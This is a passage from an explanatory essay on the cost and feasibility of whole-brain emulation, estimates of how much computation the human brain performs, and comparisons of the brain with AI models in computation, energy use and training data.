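A price per neuron also doesn't account for how much tissue must be imaged for each one. A human brain has about 14,000 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron, roughly 50 times as much as a fly's. A multi-beam electron microscope needs about 70 seconds to image that volume, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of running one at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Imaging alone would therefore cost $19 to $97 per human neuron. Even with perfect tracing software, the total wouldn't fall to $1 per neuron unless imaging became at least 20 times cheaper.

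### The $100 million mouse

Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and could take up to 17 years. Schons found brain emulation absurd at the time. He now thinks that expansion microscopy, an AI tool called PATHFINDER, and protein barcodes have made a mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million.

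Proofreading made up more than 95% of Wellcome's total, so nearly all of the saving has to come from reducing it. PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, was trained on thousands of human-checked examples to recognize what real neurons look like. When tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the resulting neuron is and rejects implausible joins. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

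Dividing Wellcome's proofreading costs by 80 leaves about $90 million to $260 million, or roughly $290 million to $560 million with imaging included. PATHFINDER could therefore account for most of the fall from billions of dollars, but it doesn't get the cost down to $100 million. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions" and further ones in the tens of millions, which seems more realistic. Even that may be too low, because he also says that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, which comes to $70 billion for 70 million neurons before any saving.

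PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. The 80-fold saving suggests that this means an hour of a person's time. If so, proofreading a mouse's brain would take 7.4 million hours, which would use up the $100 million even at $15 an hour. A human brain would take 18 billion hours, or 9 million people working for a year, so mapping one requires almost entirely automatic proofreading.

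Protein barcodes might help software trace neurons. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organization, uses viruses to give neurons the genes for 18 different proteins. Each neuron makes its own combination of them, which serves as its barcode, and antibodies later show which ones it made. If a piece of tissue is damaged or missing, software can still match the parts of a neuron on either side of the gap by their barcodes. In a test on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

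But the test used tissue expanded only five-fold, barely enough to resolve the thinnest axons. Getting the genes into every neuron is also hard, since one of the better viruses injected into the bloodstream reaches just 5% to 20% of the brain's cells. And neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so a human donor would need gene therapy before death.

Expansion microscopy and barcodes both work in small samples, but a mouse brain is 500,000 times the size of LICONN's sample and 50,000 times the size of E11's. PATHFINDER seems most likely to cut costs soon, because it works with the electron microscope images that laboratories already produce. Schons says many experts expect proofreading to be nearly solved soon. He estimates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion, based on a simple extrapolation from the mouse.

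### Recording a living brain

Modellers also need recordings of living neurons, but brain tissue scatters light, which limits how deep a microscope can detect the glow of active cells. Ordinary fluorescence microscopes reach 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less, and reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. Three-photon microscopes reach about 1.3 millimetres at best, but they are slower and heat the tissue more.

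The largest recordings of this kind cover about a million neurons near the surface of a mouse's brain, or 1.4% of the brain's total, and measure each one twice a second. That is too slow to show individual spikes. Recording more neurons makes this problem worse, because the microscope's laser moves from point to point and has less time for each neuron.

Electrodes can detect every spike, but only from neurons close to them. During brain operations, surgeons have used a thin probe to record up to about 100 human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Neuralink's brain implant has 1,024 electrodes. Even if each electrode picked up a different neuron, recording a whole human brain would take 84 million implants, and inserting them would destroy the brain.

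Methods that work from outside the skull are much safer but cannot distinguish individual neurons. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after neurons become active. Each measurement in a typical high-resolution scan combines the effects of activity in tens of thousands of neurons. Electrodes on the scalp respond within milliseconds, but each picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons.

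A more speculative idea is "neural dust", proposed implants 50 to 100 micrometres wide that use ultrasound for power and communication. A 50-micrometre cube has about nine times the volume of a human brain per neuron, so one implant for every neuron wouldn't fit in the skull. Each implant would have to record many neurons or be far smaller.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible, and they see no foreseeable way to do it in a mouse, except perhaps with neural dust. Emulating a mammal's brain will therefore probably depend on predicting what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

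Researchers have one large dataset for testing the idea in a mammal. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex for nearly 20 hours in total, then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The images contain about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the tracings of just over 1,700 axons.

### Digital twins

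A digital twin of a brain is a model of one living person's brain that its makers update with new measurements. Most twins need far less data than an emulation because they don't represent the person's individual neurons.

The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes brain models of 6,986 people from 16 countries, some healthy and some with dementia or milder cognitive problems. Each model has 90 brain regions, and each region has one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. Researchers adjusted the models until their simulated fMRI signals resembled each person's scan. In a test on 2,018 of the participants, personal models matched the scans 12% better on average than models fitted to a group.

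In the twins, the settings that control each region's excitability correlated weakly (0.27 on average) with the amount of grey matter there, which the team hadn't used to fit the models. But each region in these models represents nearly a billion neurons. The models can help researchers study how ageing or disease changes activity across the brain, but they are too coarse to represent a particular memory or skill.

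Simulating more neurons doesn't make up for a lack of detail in the brain scan. Fudan University's Digital Brain simulates 86 billion neurons, but the team tuned it to fMRI signals. Its simulated signals had a correlation of about 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex, but many different arrangements of 86 billion neurons could match the scan equally well.

Some models of animal brains are much more detailed. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. It could predict how individual neurons would respond to images that weren't in its training data. The researchers could also adapt it to a new mouse by retraining only the parts that handle input and output. But training adjusted the network's connections to make its predictions accurate, not to match the mouse's wiring, so it is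 a simulation, like the human twins.

The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang. She and her co-authors judge digital twins of the brain by the data behind them instead of by how many neurons they simulate, and propose a "measurement-defined emulation scale". A twin's accuracy depends on how fine the measurements are, how much of the brain they cover and how often researchers can repeat them. They think mapping every synapse in a human brain is far beyond what is technically and economically feasible. They suggest combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistics about cell types and circuits, and MRI of the whole brain.

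The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* points out that electron microscopy generally needs fixed tissue, so it can't follow a living person's brain as it changes. The finest data in a digital twin of a person's brain would therefore come from other people's brains or from surgically removed tissue. This is a serious problem for copying a living person. For the argument about machine intelligence, copying any working human-level mind would be enough, but even that requires sufficiently detailed and complete measurements, and the review gives good reasons to doubt that these are close.

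### When could it happen?

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times as high, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until almost 2100.

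The Allen Institute article that forecasts a few decades is based on the 2025 survey. It quotes Schons and another of the survey's authors and repeats the estimate of three to eight years for flies and zebrafish, so its forecast isn't independent support for these dates.

Schons's dates depend on costs falling a long way. He estimates that a human wiring map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, but that a complete human emulation, which would need such a map and much else, would cost only tens of billions. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic minds rather than copies of particular people.

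Progress in mapping mouse brains should show fairly soon whether these forecasts are too optimistic. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping whole brains. Two of its projects each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, ten times the size of the MICrONS sample. One of them appears to have been affected by changes to the agency's funding priorities in early 2025, although its technical work seems to be continuing. According to Schons, the programme also aims to have the infrastructure for a complete map of a mouse brain by 2033.

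Schons expects AI to speed up parts of this work enormously, but not all of it. Software can trace neurons faster every year, but chemistry limits how quickly tissue can be fixed, stained and expanded.

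## How much computation does thinking take if the biology is not copied?

A functional estimate is the amount of computation a machine needs to match what a brain can do, by any method. It can be far lower than the amount an emulation needs. For example, multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method requires 16 single-digit multiplications and some adding, which might take a person a minute. An emulation of that person, running at $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, would perform $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations in the same minute to get the same answer, almost all of them to simulate synapses and ion channels.

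Arithmetic is an easy case for machines because people are bad at it. Nobody knows how much of the brain's work a machine could skip when it recognises a face or plans a journey, so most estimates start from the brain and work out how much computation would be enough. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares this to planning a bridge with only one other bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who advised him, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, a machine would save much less computation on those tasks than a calculator does on sums.

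### Moravec's retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a convenient starting point because scientists know roughly what it does and can measure its inputs and outputs. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared it with the vision programs that robots used. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting on edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

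$$10^{6} \times 10 \times 100 = 10^{9} \text{ instructions per second}$$

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec's estimate for the whole brain is $10^{14}$ instructions per second. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would be this powerful in the 2020s. If his estimate is used, the prediction was about right. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 an Nvidia V100 chip, which cost roughly $10,000, could perform about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s.

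The weak step is the multiplication by 100,000, which assumes that every piece of brain does as much useful computing as a piece of retina of the same size. Moravec himself called this extrapolation risky. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got $10^{13}$, a tenth of his later figure of $10^{14}$. Neither volume nor neuron count measures computation. Much of the brain's volume is long-distance wiring, so $10^{14}$ might be too high. But it might also be too low, because signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, and the retina lacks some of the more complicated processing that happens in the branches of cortical neurons.

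The figure for the retina is also open to doubt, because the retina may do more than detect edges and movement. Some deep neural networks (artificial networks with many layers) that predict the spikes of retinal cells use around $10^7$ FLOP/s per cell or more. A million cells would need $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But much simpler models predict the spikes nearly as well. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described one that filters the image and then applies a single nonlinear step. Its predictions had a correlation of about 80% with real cells' responses to a film of natural scenes. The cells' responses to two showings of the film had a correlation of only 85% to 90% with each other, so a bigger network could improve the predictions only slightly.

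The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar estimates from other parts of the brain. In 2005, he scaled up a program that locates sounds and got $10^{14}$ calculations per second. He also scaled up a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement, and got $10^{15}$. These results agree well, but both assume that one well-understood part is typical of the rest. Kurzweil allowed much more, up to $10^{19}$, for a simulation that would reproduce a particular person's personality.

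### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The organisation wanted to know when AI might be able to do what people do. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating the computation required. The table shows his own range for the first method and earlier estimates he reviews for the second and fourth. The energy limit is worked out below.

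| Method | Figures in FLOP/s | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Count the brain's mechanisms that matter for performing tasks | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | Plausible |
| Match the function of one part and scale up | Mostly $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ | Deserves less weight |
| Apply physical limits to the brain's energy use | At most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ | Unlikely that more is needed, but the argument isn't airtight |
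| Compare the brain's internal communication with a computer's | $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ | Possibly informative, but he hadn't checked it |

For the first method, Carlsmith counts how often a spike reaches a synapse and how much arithmetic each arrival requires:

$$(10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 1) \times (1 \text{ to } 100) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

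The first term is the number of synapses, the second is the number of spikes each synapse receives per second, and the third is the number of FLOP per spike. One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving neuron. 100 FLOP is enough to include effects that rise and fade over time, and he thinks a similar number would cover learning.

Spikes are rarer than many earlier estimates assumed. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second. But spikes use so much energy that, by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie's calculation, neurons in the cortex firing 1.8 times a second on average would use more than the whole brain normally does. At one calculation a second per connection, Kurzweil's method gives $10^{14}$ a second.

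Simulating when neurons fire also takes computation, and the amount depends on the model. If each of 100 billion neurons is as simple as a unit in an artificial neural network and updates every 10 milliseconds, the total is $10^{13}$ FLOP/s. Izhikevich's model takes about $10^{15}$, and a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model about $10^{17}$, which Carlsmith considers more than enough. He adds little for neuropeptides and other slow chemical signals, because they are released less often and tend to affect whole groups of cells. Even a signal that is essential to behaviour can take very little arithmetic to represent. These signals have caused serious trouble for models of worms because measurements are lacking.

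This first method is a simplified emulation. The top of Carlsmith's range is close to the $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s that an emulation with event-driven synapses needs. To get down to $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a modeller also has to leave out biological detail that doesn't affect what the brain can do, and nobody has shown exactly which detail that is.

Moravec and Kurzweil based their estimates on the second method, matching functions. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler applied it to AI systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate, and concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is probably enough for everything the brain does. With this method, it is hard to know what share of the brain does the same job as the program, and whether the program does the whole job.

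For the fourth method, the research project AI Impacts estimated how many messages the brain's connections carry each second, and how many FLOP/s a computer with the same communication capacity usually has. But the ratio of communication to arithmetic may be very different in brains and computers.

Some experts make the related argument that a single neuron may not do much computation, because it receives and sends only a limited amount of information. The output of the whole brain is also limited. Meister put various human motor outputs at 10 to 40 bits a second. But a short output can take a huge amount of computation to produce. Mathematicians needed about 900 years of processor time to find the prime factors of one number of roughly 800 bits. The argument may still be right about neurons, which presumably don't solve problems like that one, but it needs a further reason to think that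 what they do takes little computation.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. He also warns that the experts he spoke to weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.

Much of the disagreement among those experts was about where the burden of proof lies. Some start with simple models that have worked and want evidence before adding anything, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Current neuroscience can't provide either kind of evidence, so two people can look at the same experiments and reach estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude.

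### The energy ceiling

The third method relies on physics. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, which depends only on temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

$$E = k T \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase no more than

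$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits per second}$$

Anders Sandberg's 2016 calculation, which Carlsmith cites, gives a limit of $1.6 \times 10^{22}$. This is more than twice the correct limit because the calculation uses a minimum energy of $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, less than half the correct value.

This is a ceiling rather than an estimate, because it assumes that the brain spends all its energy erasing bits with perfect efficiency. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells actually use 100,000 to 100 million times the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives $7 \times 10^{13}$ to $7 \times 10^{16}$, which falls inside Carlsmith's range. The match shouldn't be given too much weight, because a bit that passes through a synapse isn't equivalent to a FLOP.

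Converting the ceiling into FLOP/s takes two further assumptions. The first is that each operation erases at least one bit. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for operations that erase nothing, and in theory a computer could work mostly with those. The second is that a digital computer can match each useful operation in the brain with about one of its own. It certainly can't do that for every physical event in the brain. Tracking all the molecules in a glass of water would take far more than $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, even though the water does no useful computing. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of $10^{27}$ FLOP/s for simulating the states of the brain's protein complexes exceeds the ceiling without contradicting it, because most of that arithmetic would describe chemistry rather than thought.

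### Is one neuron a deep network?

The most striking evidence for a high estimate comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who asked how large an artificial neural network has to be to do what a single cortical neuron does (preprint 2020, published in Neuron in 2021). They fed random signals into a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron through 1,278 synaptic inputs, then trained networks to predict the neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. In the preprint, the network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each and explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

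Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage of the membrane around them. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

Carlsmith counts about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond the seven-layer network predicts. That is $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s for one neuron and $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons, which is two million times his central figure.

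Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had reached a similar total in 2015 by a different method. He argued that Kurzweil had relied on outdated neuroscience and left out dendritic spikes, electrical pulses that arise in a neuron's branches before any signal reaches the cell body. He thought that including them made a single neuron resemble a small image-recognition network. He estimated that the brain performs about $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, and considered this a lower bound because it ignored proteins, genes and glial cells. He concluded that computers were unlikely to match human processing soon.

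There are good reasons to doubt Dettmers's number. Nearly all the computation in his model takes place in the cerebellum. Doctors have described a few adults who were born without one, and although they have trouble with movement and speech, they can think and hold conversations. Dettmers also chose to represent the spread of electric charge through a neuron with convolution, a computationally demanding operation that image-recognition networks use. He knew of brain-simulation methods that need less computation, but he preferred convolution because a program can learn its parameters from data.

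Beniaguev's result is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that a neuron needs that much computation. The team said that a smaller network might well do the same job. Even a direct simulation might take less computation. A compartment with Hodgkin-Huxley equations takes roughly 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, so the network's 20 million FLOP per millisecond would be enough for 20,000 compartments, far more than detailed models of one neuron usually have. The network ran about 2,000 times as fast as the model it copied, but running time is a poor guide to the number of operations because deep networks suit modern chips very well.

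The brain's energy use is another reason to doubt that it does the equivalent of $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s of useful work. If it did, and erased one bit per operation, its energy use would be within a factor of four of the theoretical minimum. Laughlin's estimates put it at least 100,000 times above that minimum.

A system can also be hard to predict without being able to do useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but could not be used as one. To test what neurons can compute, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a living one to do a task their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons compute far more than simple models of them suggest. Christiano was very sceptical that the experiment would work.

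A further argument comes from Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs the AI company Anthropic. A neuron's branches form a tree, and he suggested that each branch mostly adds up its own inputs and applies some simple nonlinear function to the total. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for each nonlinear function. Treating the neuron as a single unit costs 1,010 FLOP per update. Splitting it into ten branches of 100 inputs each costs 1,120:

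$$10 \times (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1{,}120$$

A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate version would take only about 11 times as much computation as the simple one. But this assumes that the program updates every synapse at every step. If it updates synapses only when spikes arrive and still has to update 100 or more branches every millisecond, the branches could multiply the total computation by 100 or even 1,000. One neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted also doubted that small networks of this kind capture what branches do.

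### Does the task need every spike?

Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict individual spikes to the millisecond. Thinking probably doesn't require that much precision, at least in most of the brain. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike among millions in a simulated network, and within half a second the whole pattern of firing was different. Random events often shift the timing of spikes in real brains, yet people still think coherently. In many circuits, the average rate of firing may be all that matters. Exceptions include the circuits that barn owls use to locate sounds, where timing differences of a millisecond or less carry information.

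When the function of a small neural circuit is known, a program can sometimes reproduce it while leaving out much of the biology. For example, one neuron in a locust helps it jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think the chemical and electrical processes inside that neuron in effect take logarithms, add and multiply. A computer could do the same calculation in a few steps without modelling the cell.

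In crabs and lobsters, a group of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that move the stomach. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, varying the synapse strengths and the properties of each cell. Very different versions produced almost the same rhythm. A model of the circuit therefore doesn't have to reproduce one exact set of biological values, which helps because those values are hard to measure. This doesn't by itself reduce the computation, because each version takes just as long to run. A programmer would save computation only by producing the rhythm directly, without simulating the neurons.

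That may be harder than it looks. Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit who worked with Prinz, told Carlsmith that some of the biological machinery exists to let the animal switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do. A program that matched only the steady rhythm would miss part of what the circuit does. Neuroscientists know even less about what circuits deep in the human cortex are for, so they can't yet say which details a functional copy could leave out.

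### Enough computing power is not a program

Even a reliable estimate would only show how powerful a computer needs to be. Carlsmith stresses that a computer that powerful would still need the right software to be intelligent. In 2020, the supercomputer Fugaku could already perform about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, 400 times his central figure, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. His estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

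Moravec believed that faster hardware was what AI researchers needed most. In an exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked him whether that meant society should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire all the others. Moravec thought intelligence relies mostly on unconscious skills, which require much accumulated knowledge as well as computing power. He proposed to build that knowledge in stages, with robots that would repeat the evolution of the human brain.

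Machine learning offers another way to get the knowledge into a program, but training a network takes far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network from 2015, needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify one picture, and training it took about $10^{19}$, a billion times as many. Even if $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level mind, producing it could take a vast amount of computation, along with data and methods that the estimate doesn't cover.

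## Is artificial intelligence more efficient than the brain?

Today's AI probably needs less computation than a brain to produce an answer, but it needs far more computation, energy and text to learn how. The size of these gaps is uncertain because nobody knows how much computation the brain does. The gaps are also weak evidence of what is possible. The brain shows that 20 watts is enough for the one design that evolution produced, but other designs might need much more or much less.

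### Running a trained model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. To produce one, the model multiplies and adds roughly once for each parameter it uses. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, a bit like the strengths of synapses.) The French company Mistral (2026) says its model Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for any one token. Gerke, in *Large 4*, had reported 49 billion for the preview version, which makes little difference here. Each token therefore takes about

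$$2 \times 5.2 \times 10^{10} \approx 10^{11} \text{ FLOP}$$

At 50 tokens a second, several times as fast as most people read, the model needs $5.2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain is $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, about 190 times as much. The formula leaves out comparing each new token with the earlier text, which requires substantial computation in long documents.

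Comparing computation per task is fairer than comparing it per second, because a machine may need many more words than a person to solve the same problem. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s performs $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in an hour. Mistral's model could write about 35 million tokens, or some 260 novels, with that much computation. The model therefore uses less computation than a person on a one-hour task unless it needs more text than that. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, however, an hour of brain computation is only enough for 350,000 tokens, and an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task step by step) can easily process that many.

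The comparison is meaningful only if the model does the task as well as the person would. It also favours the model, because during that hour the person's brain is seeing, hearing and controlling a body as well as doing the task, and it is learning, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

A single copy of a large network needs more chips for memory than for arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, Mistral's model takes up about a terabyte, more than 13 H100 chips can hold, although it uses only 5% of its parameters for each token. In *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on LessWrong, Jacob Cannell calculated that a single GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's own speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. It would take about 1,000 GPUs to hold the network, and those GPUs could then run about 1,000 copies of it, so running only one would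 waste most of their computing power. Companies avoid this waste by having the same chips answer many people at once.

### Learning

Thirty years is about $9.5 \times 10^8$ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central estimate a brain performs about $9.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the age of 30. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or about 530 times as much.

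Grok 4's training run was still the largest of known size in mid-2026. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models may well have used more. But as of October 2026, there seem to be no public estimates for the closed models that lead the field.

Both comparisons depend heavily on how much computation the brain does:

| If matching the brain takes | Mistral Large 4, at 50 tokens a second, uses | Training Grok 4 took |
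|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ FLOP/s | About half as much | 53,000 times a brain's first 30 years |
| $10^{15}$ FLOP/s | 1/190 as much | 530 times |
| $10^{17}$ FLOP/s | 1/19,000 as much | 5 times |

The more computation the brain does, the better AI compares with it in both columns. Training Grok 4 would have taken as much computation as 30 years of brain activity if the brain performed about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's plausible range.

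A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, while every person grows up separately. At the central estimate, training Grok 4 took as much computation as the brains of 530 people perform while growing up. If its copies did the work of more than 530 people, training would take less computation per worker than growing up does.

But the final training run is only part of the computing that goes into developing a model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. If the same was true of xAI, the break-even point would rise to more than 2,000 people. The brain's evolution could also be counted as development, but nobody has a good way to measure what it took, and a company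 doesn't have to repeat it to hire people.

### Energy

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 million kilowatt-hours, about the amount 59,000 brains use in 30 years.

The estimate starts from 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, each with a maximum power of 700 watts. Epoch AI then roughly doubles the power to cover the other equipment in the servers and adds 20% for cooling and power conversion. Finally, it takes three quarters of the result, because chips in training rarely draw their full power:

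$$2.46 \times 10^{8} \times 0.7 \times 2.03 \times 1.2 \times 0.75 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{8} \text{ kWh}$$

The number of chip-hours is the weakest part, because it relies on vague public statements by xAI.

The gap in energy is about 110 times as large as the gap in computation. Each H100 averaged roughly $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, more than half of Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, but used about 1,260 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. So if the brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, it gets about 110 times as much computation from each joule. If it performs only $10^{13}$, the chips are already about as efficient as the brain, and Grok 4 used more energy only because it needed far more operations to learn. Engineers would then gain more from better training methods than from better chips. If the brain performs $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, it gets about 11,000 times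 as much computation per joule, and better chips would help more.

Brains don't work without bodies, and counting the whole resting body reduces the ratio from 59,000 to about 12,000. People also use energy when they heat homes, drive cars and buy things. Epoch AI's figures for the United States imply about 81,000 kilowatt-hours per person per year, so training Grok 4 used as much energy as about 130 Americans do in their first 30 years. (This comparison somewhat favors Grok 4, because its total counts electricity, while the American figure counts the fuel burned to produce it.) Most of the energy Americans use has nothing to do with learning, but replacing workers with machines wouldn't save it, because the people would still be there using it.

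A chatbot uses very little energy to answer a single message. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to respond to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given a lower figure for a ChatGPT prompt, 0.34 watt-hours, as the programmer Simon Willison notes on his blog. A brain uses that much in about a minute. A person who needs ten minutes to write a reply uses several times as much energy in the brain alone. AI agents use much more energy than chatbots because they read more, write more and work longer on each problem.

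Leaving the reply to a chatbot usually increases total energy use if the person would be awake anyway. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, who found that demanding mental work uses only about 5% more energy than rest. For a 20-watt brain, that is one extra watt, so someone would have to think hard for 36 minutes to use an extra 0.6 watt-hours.

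### Data

People learn language from far fewer words than AI does. Children have usually heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much training text a language model needs. It limits teams to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The 2023 winners did better on the competition's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. So a model can learn a good deal of grammar from about as much text as a child encounters. But the tests cover much less than a 13-year-old can do, and teams could train on the same text many times. In the 2024 competition, entries that used more computation generally scored higher, which suggests that computation can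 partly make up for limited data.

People learn from their senses as well as from words. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion images in 64 years, at five a second, and that each has about 100,000 bits after compression. That comes to $10^{15}$ bits, against about $10^{14}$ for Llama 3's text at ten bits a word. By this count, people learn from more data than language models do. But people who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well, so most of those bits can't be essential. Cannell suggests that children need fewer words than language models partly because they learn what words refer to by seeing and handling things, while a language model has to work it out from text alone.

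Games allow a more direct comparison, because people and programs both learn by playing them. DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero and the closely related AlphaGo Zero needed at least 100 times as many games as a human professional. Cannell describes AlphaZero's training as 100,000 updates of 4,000 board positions each. That comes to 400 million positions, or 4 million games at about 100 positions a game. He instead counts 4 million positions, which seems to be an arithmetic mistake, and so argues that AlphaZero reached the level of a human Go champion after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years. Carlsmith gives a figure of about 5 million games for AlphaGo Zero.

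Other programs have done better. EfficientZero, another of Cannell's examples, learned to play Atari games at a human level after two hours of practice on each. It made up for the short practice by simulating a huge number of possible moves. People also plan ahead, but they can consider far fewer moves in the same time, so they seem to learn more from each one.

### How fast is AI becoming more efficient?

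Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. If that pace continued, it would take nine more halvings, or about six years (with a range of four to 11), before a model as good as Grok 4 could be trained with the computation of a 30-year-old brain.

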